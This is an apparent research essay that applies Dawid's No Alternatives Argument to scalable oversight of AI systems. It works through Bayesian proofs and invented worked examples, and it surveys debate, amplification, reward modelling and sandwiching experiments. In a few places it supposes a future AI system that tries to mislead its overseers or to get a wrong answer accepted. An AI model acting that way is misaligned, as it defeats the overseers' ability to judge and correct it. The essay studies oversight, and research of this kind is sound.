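# Does a lack of rival proposals support an untested AI oversight method? Dawid's No Alternatives Argument applied to alignment research

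## The argument and the oversight problem it might be applied to

In the philosophy of science, the No Alternatives Argument is the inference that if researchers have searched long and hard for rivals to a theory and found none, the theory is more likely to hold up than it seemed before the search. Richard Dawid, a philosopher of science at Stockholm University with a doctorate in theoretical physics, developed the argument to explain why many physicists trust string theory, which nobody has been able to test.

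An AI safety team can be in a similar position. Suppose it has one proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than its members, but cannot yet test it on such systems. The team and its colleagues elsewhere have spent years looking for a better proposal. Does their failure to find one make the existing proposal more likely to work?

Dawid's No Alternatives Argument, applied to AI oversight, is that a lack of rival proposals gives some support to an untested method. If there were many workable ways to supervise AI systems, somebody would probably have found a second one by now. So there are probably few, and where there are few candidates, the one already proposed has better odds of being good. One objection is that people's failure to think of rivals doesn't affect whether the method works.

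### From string theory to a general argument

String theory is a candidate for a single theory of all the forces of nature, including gravity. Dardashti and Hartmann explain in *Assessing Scientific Theories* that it has so far made no testable predictions of its own, and that testing any it might make would take energies beyond the reach of a laboratory. Many of its proponents have still trusted it for decades. Dawid examined the reasons for that trust in journal articles in 2006 and 2009, which called one of them "the argument of no choice", and at greater length in a 2013 book, *String Theory and the Scientific Method*. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014, printed in a philosophy journal in 2015), Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger then put the reasoning in mathematical form and proved that, under a handful of assumptions, a failed search for alternatives raises a theory's probability.

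In the version that Dawid (2017) gives in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, the premise holds only if scientists have searched intensely and for a considerable time for another theory that solves the same scientific problem, and have not yet found a suitable one. The argument is named after this premise, which can mislead, because Dawid and colleagues are explicit that the argument does not conclude that no alternatives exist.

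Dawid's book presents two other arguments alongside the No Alternatives Argument. According to the meta-inductive argument, if earlier theories of a similar kind in a field tended to pass their tests once tests became possible, a new one probably will too. The other argument is based on unexpected explanations, where a theory that physicists built to solve one problem turns out to solve several more. Dawid holds that the three arguments work best together.

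Other fields share string theory's predicament. Dawid and colleagues mention palaeontology and anthropology, where researchers depend on whatever scarce evidence they happen to find in the ground.

### What counts as support

Dawid uses "confirm" in the sense of Bayesian confirmation theory, which treats a person's confidence in a claim as a probability and describes how new evidence should change it. Evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability, however slightly. This is much weaker than the meaning in everyday speech, and often in physics, where to confirm a theory is to establish it beyond reasonable doubt.

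Take the team from the opening, with invented numbers. Its members give their proposal a 20% chance of working. They think a fruitless search for rivals would be 60% likely if the proposal works and 40% likely if it does not. After the fruitless search, the probability that the proposal works is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27.

The search has confirmed the proposal, but only in the sense of raising the team's probability for it from 20% to 27%. Had the team started at 5%, the same evidence would have raised it to only about 7%. This is why Dawid separates plain confirmation from significant confirmation, which requires evidence strong enough to give a theory a substantial probability from a wide range of starting points, including low ones. He says that showing that some kind of evidence provides plain confirmation is too weak a result to be interesting by itself.

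Dawid calls this kind of support "non-empirical confirmation". Critics including the cosmologist George Ellis and the physicist Carlo Rovelli objected that the term makes an untested theory sound as if it no longer needed testing. Dawid replies that the term does not mean this, and that no field of science has yet produced a case of conclusive confirmation without empirical tests. In *Non-Empirical But Scientific*, a 2017 letter in the journal *Inference*, Dawid called empirical confirmation "the ultimate judge over a theory's fate".

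"Non-empirical" is a slightly awkward label, because a failed search is something people observe. It differs from ordinary empirical evidence in that the theory doesn't predict it. If string theory one day yielded a precise prediction and the measurements agreed, those measurements would be ordinary evidence. Ordinary evidence supports a theory by eliminating competitors that conflict with the data, including ones nobody has thought of. This support can be strong. If a theory starts at 20% and strictly implies a result that would have a one-in-ten chance of occurring if the theory were false, observing that result raises the theory's probability to about 71%.

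Physicists' struggle to think of alternatives to string theory is a fact about the research process, not something the theory predicts. It can bear on the theory only if something connects the two. Dardashti and Hartmann illustrate such a connection with yellow fingers, which are evidence of heart disease even though they do not cause it. Smoking tends to produce both, so a doctor who sees yellow fingers suspects smoking and worries about the patient's heart.

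In the No Alternatives Argument, the number of possible rivals plays the role of smoking. Underdetermination is philosophers' term for cases where several theories fit the existing data but make different predictions about future data. If underdetermination is severe, dozens of theories may fit what scientists know, and the one they wrote down would be right about the next experiment only by luck. If only one or two theories fit, their chances are far better. A small number of possible theories would also explain why a long search found no alternatives. The failed search is therefore evidence that there are few rivals, which in turn supports the theory scientists already have.

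A search for rivals may fail even if many exist, because the searchers were not clever or diligent enough or because the problem is too hard for anyone at present. Dawid concedes that someone who finds this explanation plausible from the start will gain little from the argument.

Scientists with plenty of data also rely on this inference, which is Dawid's best answer to the worry that it is special pleading for theories without data. In the late 1990s two groups of astronomers measured how the brightness of a certain type of distant exploding star varies with redshift, the stretching of its light. The pattern suggested that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Nobody seriously doubted the measurements, but a consensus formed only several years later, after astronomers had ruled out other explanations or made them look unlikely. To accept the result, they had to infer from the lack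 of any convincing alternative in sight that there probably was none. The example shows that the inference is respectable. We learn less from it about how strongly the inference can support a theory when there are no measurements, and Dawid leaves that to be settled case by case.

Dawid's argument concerns the probability that a theory is viable, rather than true. A theory is viable if its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within a stated range of tests, such as all particle experiments up to a certain energy. Some of the most successful theories in physics are not strictly true. The standard model of particle physics, for example, leaves out gravity, and physicists know that it can only approximate something deeper. A philosopher might reasonably give its truth a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, but still give a higher probability to its viability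 at the energies of today's colliders. Using viability also excludes theories that predict nothing, since they can neither agree nor disagree with data.

### Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

Developers train many AI models partly on human judgement. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how well this can work. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person could not demonstrate the behaviour but can recognise a good attempt. For a third group, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after hearing it explained, because a flaw would be too subtle to notice without help.

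Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker overseer reliably judge or train a more capable AI system, even on tasks of that last sort. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, add that the supervision must stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Four proposals come up often in the literature.

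In debate, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human then judges which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a single move by a champion program but can count the score once two copies of the program have finished the game.

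Iterated amplification builds a training signal for hard questions from answers to easier ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person breaks a question into parts, several copies of the current AI system answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder round.

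Recursive reward modelling starts from a reward model. This is a program that uses a user's feedback to learn what the user wants, then scores an AI agent's behaviour during training. When a task is too complex for the user to evaluate alone, agents trained earlier help the user evaluate the next agent. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, and warn that success "is not guaranteed".

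*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes weak-to-strong training as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The hope is that the strong model will learn the task the labels were meant to convey without also learning the weaker model's mistakes.

People have already begun to work out what it would take to rely on just one of these methods. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) drafts a debate-based safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe. It concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers will need much better techniques before they can rely on it.

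### Tests with a stand-in for the weaker overseer

Scalable oversight methods are hard to test directly. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues could say this was because no AI system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, so the situation the methods are meant for had not arisen. Better models alone do not solve the problem, because an experimenter still needs the right answer to find out whether an overseer judged correctly. Where right answers are available, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, developers would train on them directly and would not need an AI judge. Scalable oversight is needed for the tasks where nobody has the right answers.

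So researchers stage the situation, and the best-known design for doing this is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. In an example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a medical text.

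Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which participants could only chat with the model and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used specialised exam questions. The other used questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. With the model's help, participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers had to take steps to keep the overseers weak. On each task, they excluded the answers of one of the five participants, who did very well unaided, because someone who scores 89% without help cannot stand in for a weak overseer.

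More recent experiments often use a second model as the overseer. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems while a smaller model, kept unchanged, judged its solutions. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The experimenters used the correct answers to check the judge's verdicts, but not to train the model, except in one comparison run.

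These are sensible experiments, and failing them would count heavily against a method, but passing them is harder to interpret. The gap in ability between a small model and a somewhat larger one may be a poor guide to the gap between people and a system far more capable than they are, and there is some evidence that the size of the gap matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of oversight across four games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A future system might also try to mislead its overseers, and do so more skilfully than any model in the experiments.

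*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. The paper says developers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, and that the methods may not carry over to more capable ones. If string theory turns out to be wrong, physicists will have spent decades on the wrong theory, but people who rely on a faulty oversight method may learn of the fault from a system they have already deployed.

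Searches up to late 2026 found no published work that applies Dawid's argument to AI alignment, so the application is this report's own. The closest work addresses what should count as evidence in alignment research more generally. For example, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) builds on a series of essays by Nora Ammann on the forum LessWrong and proposes rules such as preregistration.

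When the argument is applied to oversight, the oversight method replaces the theory, and a stated set of requirements for oversight replaces the scientific problem. A rival is then a different way of meeting the same requirements, not a variant that changes only a detail. Viability has no exact counterpart, but the closest is that the method would lead its overseers to correct verdicts on every system within a stated range of capability. The claim has to include the range because a method could be viable for systems slightly more capable than their overseers and useless for systems far more capable.

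## How the argument raises a probability, and by how much

The safety team in the opening example raised its probability from 20% to 27% because its members had decided that a search for rivals was more likely to fail if their proposal works (60%) than if it does not (40%). Nothing in the example justified that difference. Whether an oversight method works does not directly affect whether people think of another one. The model that Dawid and colleagues published in 2015 derives the difference from a third quantity, the number of possible rivals. The model also helps show how small the support can be.

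### Four variables and three arrows

T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning it agrees with all past and future observations. (Elsewhere Dawid prefers the term viability, which requires agreement only within a stated range of tests.) F is the observation that scientists have searched for an alternative and not yet found one. Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anybody has thought of them. D is search difficulty, which combines how hard the problem is, how clever the searchers are, and what computers, experiments and mathematics are available to them. The levels of D need no exact meaning as long as a higher level means a harder search.

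Y is the strangest of the four because it includes theories that nobody has written down. To count, an alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints as the existing theory, fit the same data and make different predictions about some set of future experiments. Two theories with identical predictions count as one, so Dawid and colleagues treat the Copenhagen and de Broglie–Bohm versions of quantum mechanics as a single theory. Changing the value of a parameter doesn't make a new theory either. Their example is the Higgs mechanism, the accepted account of how elementary particles acquire mass. From the 1980s on, physicists were confident that it had no alternative, but they knew it could take several forms. The argument supported the mechanism in general, but not any specific form of it.

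The count also depends on the constraints, and scientists may disagree about those. In a 2016 talk about the argument, Stephan Hartmann, who co-developed the model, pointed out that physicists working on loop quantum gravity, a competitor of string theory, set different constraints from string theorists. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, quotes Carlo Rovelli's remark that people who embrace loop quantum gravity also consider it "the only game in town". Two communities can therefore use the argument at the same time to support competing theories.

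The model connects the variables with three arrows:

Y → T, Y → F, D → F.

Each arrow in the diagram stands for a direct influence. The number of possible alternatives (Y) affects both how likely the theory is to be adequate (T) and how likely a search is to find none (F). Search difficulty affects only the search's result. No arrow connects T and F, so any correlation between them must come from Y, just as the correlation between yellow fingers and heart disease comes from smoking. Statisticians call such a diagram, together with its probabilities, a Bayesian network.

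For an oversight method, T becomes the claim that the method works throughout its stated range of capability, and Y becomes the number of possible rival methods. F and D keep their original meanings.

### The five assumptions

Four kinds of probability go into the model. The probability that there are exactly k alternatives is y_k, and the probability that the search has difficulty level j is d_j. The probability that the theory is adequate if there are k alternatives is t_k. Finally, f_kj is the probability that the search finds nothing if there are k alternatives and the difficulty is j. Dawid and colleagues then assume the following:

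- A1: P(T | Y_k, F) = P(T | Y_k) for every k. For someone who already knows how many alternatives there are, the failed search carries no further information about the theory.
- A2: P(Y_k, D_j) = y_k d_j. The number of alternatives and the difficulty of the search are independent.
- A3: f_kj never rises as k rises, and never falls as j rises. More alternatives do not make an empty-handed search more likely, and greater difficulty does not make it less likely.
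- A4: t_k never rises as k rises. More alternatives do not make it more likely that scientists already have an adequate theory.
- A5: There is at least one pair of numbers i < k such that y_i and y_k are both above zero, t_i > t_k, and f_ij > f_kj at some level of difficulty that might be the actual one.

*When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) illustrates A1 with a scientist who knows that there are five alternatives but not what they are. If the scientist hears that colleagues have failed to find any of the five, the scientist learns something about the colleagues, but the theory's probability doesn't change.

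The case for A4 rests on the fallibility of scientists. Dawid and colleagues assume that when several theories fit the data, scientists have no perfectly reliable way of picking the adequate one, and often start with a fruitful theory that is wrong, such as Bohr's model of the atom. They are less likely to make that mistake when there are fewer candidates.

A3 and A4 require only that certain quantities do not move in the wrong direction, which would be true even if they did not move at all. A5 adds that they do move in at least one case. It also excludes anyone who is already certain of the number of alternatives, because a person who is sure there are exactly six cannot learn from a failed search that there are probably fewer.

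### The proof

F confirms T if P(T|F) > P(T). Multiplying both sides by P(F) turns this into P(T,F) > P(T)P(F), where P(T,F) is the probability that the theory is adequate and the search also fails. The authors therefore need to show that P(T,F) − P(T)P(F) is positive. They first write out the three probabilities:

P(T) = Σ y_k t_k

P(F) = Σ d_j y_i f_ij

P(T,F) = Σ d_j y_i t_i f_ij

The sums run over all numbers of alternatives and all levels of difficulty. A2 permits multiplying d_j by y_i, and A1 permits multiplying t_i by f_ij in the last line.

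The product P(T)P(F) contains a sum over k that P(T,F) lacks. To make the two comparable, the authors multiply P(T,F) by Σ y_k, which equals 1 and so changes nothing. Subtracting then gives

P(T,F) − P(T)P(F) = Σ d_j y_i y_k f_ij (t_i − t_k).

Half of these terms are negative or zero, so the sign of the total is not yet obvious. But every pair of numbers turns up twice. Take 2 and 5. They contribute once with i = 2 and k = 5, and once the other way round, and apart from the common factors the two contributions add up to

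f_2j (t_2 − t_5) + f_5j (t_5 − t_2) = (t_2 − t_5)(f_2j − f_5j).

Doing this for every pair, and halving the result because the sum still lists each pair in both orders, leads to the last line of the proof:

P(T,F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ d_j y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_ij − f_kj) > 0.

The factors d_j, y_i and y_k are probabilities, so they cannot be negative. If i is smaller than k, t_i − t_k is at least zero by A4 and f_ij − f_kj is at least zero by A3, so their product is at least zero. If i is larger than k, both differences are at most zero, so their product is again at least zero. A5 guarantees that at least one term of the sum is strictly positive, so the sum is strictly positive.

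Dividing the sum by P(F) gives the size of the gain, P(T|F) − P(T). Hartmann states this formula for a simpler version of the model in which the difficulty is fixed. A pair of numbers contributes much to the gain only if both numbers are reasonably probable and if the theory's prospects and the chance of finding no alternative both differ a good deal between them.

The direction of the result depends only on whether the two differences have the same sign. Eva and Hartmann reverse the sign of one and use the same algebra to prove the opposite result. In their example, the hypothesis is that God exists and Y is the number of good arguments for God's existence. More good arguments would make the hypothesis more probable, so t_k now rises with k, and failing to find a good argument lowers the hypothesis's probability. Similarly, if the method in hand were more likely to succeed when more oversight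 methods were possible, a failed search for alternatives would count against it. That assumption is less far-fetched for methods than for theories.

### Infinitely many alternatives

Many philosophers hold that infinitely many theories are compatible with any finite body of data. If they are right, it may seem pointless to ask how many alternatives there are.

Dawid and colleagues answer with a second theorem, which treats infinity as one more possible value of Y, placed after all the ordinary numbers. It requires that the theory be no more likely to be adequate with infinitely many alternatives than with any finite number, and that a search be no more likely to fail. The difference P(T,F) − P(T)P(F) then gains the extra terms

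y_∞ Σ d_j y_i (t_i − t_∞)(f_ij − f_∞j),

and none of these can be negative. The conclusion therefore stands for anyone who gives infinitely many alternatives a probability below 1. Only what the authors call a "dogmatic skeptic", who is completely certain that the number is infinite, can reject it on this ground. Hartmann adds that the theoretical constraints may cut the number of alternatives down to a finite one, even if the data alone would not.

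The theorem can rely on weak assumptions partly because it shows only that a failed search for alternatives gives some support, however small. A person who is 99% sure that the number of alternatives is infinite will still get some support from a failed search, but all of it comes from the 1% chance that the number is finite.

The 2015 paper contains a related oddity, in which someone is certain that the number of alternatives is finite, and 99% sure that there are at most three, yet has an infinite expected number of alternatives. This happens if the remaining 1% is spread over ever larger numbers k with probabilities that shrink too slowly, for example in proportion to 1/k². Evidence can make the expected number finite if the probability of the evidence falls fast enough as the number of alternatives grows, for instance by half each time the number doubles.

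A failed search meets that condition only if the searchers would be practically sure to find a solution once enough solutions existed. If there is a 5% chance that the problem is beyond them however many solutions it has, the probability of a failed search never drops below 5%, and an infinite expected number of solutions stays infinite. Search difficulty limits the argument here, and it also does so with ordinary numbers.

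### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for the same team and simplifies Y to two possibilities, that its oversight method has no rivals or that it has many. The team gives "no rivals" a probability of 0.2 and "many rivals" 0.8. It thinks the method has a 0.9 chance of working if there are no rivals and 0.2 if there are many. The search for rivals is easy or hard, with probability 0.5 each. If there are no rivals, the search is certain to find nothing. If there are many, an easy search has a 0.1 chance of finding nothing and a hard search has a 0.9 chance.

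Before the search, the probability that the method works is

P(T) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34.

A failed search changes the probabilities of the four possible situations as follows.

| Situation | Probability before | Chance of finding nothing | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, easy search | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.167 |
| No rivals, hard search | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.167 |
| Many rivals, easy search | 0.400 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
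| Many rivals, hard search | 0.400 | 0.9 | 0.600 |

Multiplying the second column by the third and adding up gives P(F) = 0.60. The last column is each product divided by 0.60. "No rivals" has gone from 0.20 to 0.33, and the probability that the method works is now

P(T|F) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.60 = 0.26 / 0.60 ≈ 0.43.

The formula from the proof gives the same answer. There is only one pair of numbers to consider, so

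P(T,F) − P(T)P(F) = 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) × [0.5 × (1 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9)] = 0.056,

and 0.056 / 0.60 is the gain of about 0.09. Nine tenths of it comes from the first product in the square brackets, which belongs to the easy search. A hard search would probably have failed anyway, so its failure carries little information.

In this example, if the method works, the probability of a failed search is 0.26 / 0.34, or about 0.76. If it does not work, the probability is 0.34 / 0.66, or about 0.52. The first figure is about one and a half times the second, the same ratio as the 60% to 40% that the opening example had to assume. Here the ratio follows from the example's other probabilities, without any direct influence of the method on the search.

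The argument has a problem because, after the failed search, the most probable situation by far is the one in the table's last row, in which there are many rivals and the search was too hard to find them. The probability that the search was hard has risen from 0.50 to 0.77, much more than the method's probability, which has risen from 0.34 to 0.43.

Dawid and colleagues warn that failing to find an alternative supports the theory, but also supports the claim that the problem is too difficult for current science, and may support that claim more. They measure support by dividing the probability after the evidence by the probability before it. In the example, this ratio is 1.53 for the claim that the search is hard and 1.27 for the method. They conclude that a successful use of the argument must also show that the failed search supports the theory more than it supports the claim about difficulty.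 Whether it does depends on the particular probabilities, and to some extent on how one measures support, so they do not expect a general proof.

The search can be hard and the method can still work, so in principle the team could become more confident of both. But difficulty weakens the argument because it could explain the failed search even if there are many rivals. The team would need a different kind of evidence to rule that explanation out. Hartmann likewise says that users of the argument need evidence that scientists would find an alternative if there were one.

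### Menon's objection and the choice of priors

The theorem guarantees that the probability rises but doesn't specify by how much. This is Menon's main objection in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018). Dawid's wider programme needs a failed search for alternatives to raise a theory's probability by more than a negligible amount, and Menon argues that the formal argument cannot guarantee this. He concludes that if the programme is to succeed, it must do so without the No Alternatives Argument in this form.

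This matters more for a failed search than for an experiment. Experimenters can agree in advance on how improbable a result must be to count as significant, but a search for alternatives has no well-specified rounds of testing to which such a threshold could apply. Dawid infers that the significance of non-empirical evidence has to be judged by absolute probabilities. These depend on the priors, which are the probabilities people held before the evidence came in.

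Menon objects that the argument yields significant support only if one gerrymanders the priors for the number of alternatives, tuning them in an implausible way. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the priors the argument needs "are in line with what can be plausibly assumed in a successful research field".

A second invented case shows why the difference between them matters. Two researchers watch the same search for rivals fail. The first thinks there are between 0 and 9 rivals, with each number equally likely. The second thinks the same about the numbers from 0 to 999. Both consider the known method as likely to work as any rival, so with k rivals its chance of being the one that works is 1/(k + 1). Both also believe there is a 10% chance that rivals were too hard for the searchers to find at all, and that otherwise the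 searchers had a 50% chance of finding each one.

The first researcher's probability that the method works rises from 29% to 55%, and the second's rises from 0.7% to 2%. The second increase is proportionally larger, but 2% is still not substantial support. Neither prior looks chosen to force a result. The priors reflect different views about how many possible methods there are, and the failed search does not bring the researchers into agreement.

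Without the 10% chance that the problem was beyond the searchers, both researchers end up at 69%. Their starting points hardly matter, and the argument gives significant support without any gerrymandering. A small doubt about the searchers makes the priors matter again, because when rivals could number in the hundreds, competent searchers' failure to find one would be so surprising that even a modest chance of incompetence becomes the better explanation.

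So Menon is right about what the theorem can guarantee, and Dawid and colleagues had already said in 2015 that scientists may put in different numbers and reach different views of the argument's strength. The remaining disagreement is over which numbers are reasonable. Dawid's reply covers only successful research fields, where a record of earlier theories that passed their tests gives scientists some grounds for expecting few alternatives. This inference from past success is the meta-inductive argument, and a field without such a record cannot assume the same prior probabilities. Wolf, who applies Dawid's approach to the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, likewise considers a failed search for alternatives insufficient by itself and asks for at least two of Dawid's three arguments together.

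### Testing how much the priors matter

Some physicists have developed ways to work with uncertain priors. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describe how this is done by gravitational-wave astronomers, who detect ripples in spacetime from colliding black holes and infer the black holes' properties. For the earliest detections, the astronomers had little idea what to expect, so they used priors that expressed ignorance. They acknowledged that some results would depend on this choice, and varied the priors to find out which ones did.

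Later, astronomers had a catalogue of collisions and could base the priors for each event on the others. Some results changed considerably. The original analysis of an event recorded in July 2017 had excluded an effective spin of zero. Effective spin measures how the two black holes rotate relative to their orbit. The new analysis no longer excluded zero, and the estimated mass fell from 45 to 38 times that of the sun.

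Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that confirmation requires both a rise in probability and scientists' confidence in their priors. The more the result depends on the priors, the more confidence scientists need in them. Without that confidence, even a large rise is only a reason for further investigation. This notion of confirmation is stricter than Dawid's, under which any rise counts, but it is close to what a safety team would want to know before acting on the probability.

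The team can run the same check on the worked example by changing the initial probability of "no rivals" and leaving everything else alone.

| Initial probability of no rivals | Method works, before the search | Method works, after the failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.207 | 0.214 |
| 0.05 | 0.235 | 0.267 |
| 0.20 | 0.340 | 0.433 |
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.667 |

The final probability ranges from 0.21 to 0.67, and most of that spread existed before the search. This search can raise the probability by at most 0.12, which happens when the initial probability of "no rivals" is about 0.41. Someone who initially thought rivals were probably plentiful will still think so afterwards. Anyone who ends up fairly confident in the method was already more confident than not before the search.

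Astronomers could replace their priors of ignorance because they later observed hundreds of similar events. Nobody has a comparable record of oversight methods that worked or failed on systems far more capable than their overseers. For now, the probability that an oversight method has few rivals is a judgement, and the table is a reason to report a range rather than a single figure.

### An empiricist's objection

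Menon accepts that the theorem establishes some confirmation. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, doubts that it establishes even this, at least to anyone who did not already believe it. An empiricist, as the term is used here, thinks that only evidence within a theory's subject matter, or evidence that another theory connects to it, can change the theory's probability. The number of alternatives is usually not evidence of that kind. Van Basshuysen argues that tying the theory's probability to that number, as A4 and A5 do, assumes what the proof was supposed to show.

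He considers several ways to defend the tie and rejects each. One defence is that scientists do in fact trust a theory more when they think it has few alternatives, but this only describes their psychology and does not show that they are right to. Another is that scientists are fairly good at choosing theories, so their choice of this one counts in its favour. That is an appeal to authority, which is already a kind of non-empirical evidence. He adds that it would be odd for scientists to raise their confidence in a theory because they believe in it, since they could repeat the step until they were certain.

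The remaining defence is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to favour any of them. Applied here, it gives a theory and each of its unconceived alternatives the same chance of being true, like tickets in a lottery. Van Basshuysen objects that scientists are not in this position, because they have reasons for holding the theory and know nothing about the unconceived alternatives.

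These points are stronger against the lottery picture than against A4. Hartmann calls the principle of indifference a natural choice, but the theorem does not use it. The theorem needs only that extra alternatives never improve the theory's chances and reduce them in at least one case. This can hold even when scientists have excellent reasons for preferring their theory, as long as those reasons are not infallible.

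Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which having fewer alternatives makes some hypotheses less probable. Ten competing hypotheses each start with a probability of 0.1. The first five imply a background hypothesis, which therefore starts at 0.5, and the other five imply that it is false. Scientists then rule out the first hypothesis. The usual Bayesian update divides its probability equally among the remaining nine, so each rises to 0.111. The background hypothesis falls to 0.444, because only four of the nine imply it. Van Basshuysen treats this fall as further evidence and updates again, which lowers the second, third, fourth and fifth hypotheses to 0.0988, below their starting probability.

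The extra step counts the same evidence twice. After the usual update, the four surviving hypotheses that imply the background hypothesis have a probability of 0.111 each, or 0.444 in total, so this update already includes the fall in the background hypothesis's probability. Van Basshuysen notes that another round of updating would lower that probability further, although nobody has learned anything new. He finds the same fault in scientists who grow more confident because they are confident.

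His general point holds even though the example fails. A4 is a premise about how a reasonable person should distribute probabilities, and probability theory doesn't require anyone to accept it. If an empiricist insists that t_k is the same for every k, then every factor (t_i − t_k) in the proof is zero, and so is the gain in probability. Van Basshuysen grants that the argument raises a theory's probability for people who accept certain principles of reasoning, and that it helps to explain why scientists find such arguments appealing, but he denies that it can persuade anyone else. The team therefore needs a separate reason to think that an oversight method is more likely to work if it has fewer rivals, and the reason that Dawid and colleagues give is about theories.

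### When difficulty is not independent

A2, the assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the search (D), is also open to doubt. Dawid and colleagues say it holds by construction, because D is meant to capture only influences on the search that are unrelated to the number of alternatives. In practice, people don't isolate those influences when they estimate difficulty. Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without this assumption.

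A2 can be dropped because, given A1, the search affects the result only through the chance of finding nothing at each number of alternatives, averaged over the levels of difficulty. If that average never rises as the number of alternatives grows, and falls somewhere that matters, the proof's pairing of terms still works. The theorem therefore holds even if Y and D are dependent, unless the dependence is strong enough to disturb this pattern.

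Dependence between the number of rivals and the difficulty of finding them can still change the size of the gain. Strict requirements for oversight might leave few possible methods and make each of them hard to find, while looser ones would leave many that are easy to find. A failed search would then be stronger evidence of few rivals than it is under independence. The opposite could also hold, if rivals are most numerous when they all rely on ideas from outside current machine learning, where present researchers are least likely to find them. In the worked example, if many rivals always meant a hard search, a failed search would raise the method's probability from 0.34 to only 0.35. And if the possibilities were one accessible rival or many obscure ones, a failed search could make the many more likely and so lower the method's probability.

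Another dependence is more worrying for oversight, and it remains even if A2 is dropped. The network has no arrow from D to T, and Dawid and colleagues consider it clear that search difficulty does not directly influence whether the theory is adequate. Yet D includes both the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the people working on it, and the researchers who fail to find a second method are often the same people who came up with the first. If the problem is too hard for them, their existing method may be worse as a result. In that case A1 fails, because a failed search is some evidence of a hard problem, which lowers the probability that the method is adequate even when the number of rivals is known.

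To see the effect in the worked example, suppose that when there are many rivals, the method has a 0.3 chance of working if the search is easy and a 0.1 chance if it is hard. The average is still 0.2, so the team still starts at 0.34, but the failed search now raises its confidence only to 0.38 instead of 0.43. If the chances are 0.4 and 0, the team ends at 0.33, slightly below where it started.

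## Whether oversight methods really lack rivals

If researchers have already found a rival to an oversight method, the No Alternatives Argument cannot be used to support it. The theorem also implies that whenever a failed search for rivals would raise the probability that a method works, a successful search must lower it. In the worked example, where searchers could find a rival only if there were many, finding one would lower that probability from 0.34 to 0.20. Anyone who wants to use the argument for an oversight method therefore has to say what would count as an alternative to it.

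### Rules for counting

Dawid and colleagues count a theory as an alternative only if it meets the same constraints, fits the same data, makes different predictions and changes more than a detail. They leave everything else to the scientific community, which they think best understands what counts as a distinct theory in its field.

Alignment researchers have no agreed rules of this kind, but each rule has a natural counterpart. The data are the results of experiments with stand-in overseers, so a method that has already failed those experiments doesn't count. Two methods make different predictions if, on some tasks, one would lead the overseer to a correct verdict and the other to a wrong one. The number of rounds in a debate and the size of the model judging it are details, while a new mechanism would change something more basic, such as who has to find an error and how. The research community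 shows that it considers protocols distinct by giving them separate names, proving separate theorems about them and testing them against each other.

The constraints become requirements. The literature on scalable oversight suggests at least four:

- The overseer reaches correct verdicts on work that the overseer could neither do nor check alone.
- The overseer can afford it. In particular, the number of human judgements grows much more slowly than the amount of work to check.
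- Developers can use the verdicts to train a system, and the training leads to correct answers.
- The method is sound, meaning that a system that tries to get a wrong answer accepted almost always fails.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that theorists have mostly asked whether a judge can check an answer, and have largely ignored whether the debaters can learn to give correct ones. In their model, debaters do not know how the judge decides and see only the verdicts. In some of the cases they construct, debaters that oppose each other never learn the correct answers, although debaters that cooperate would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

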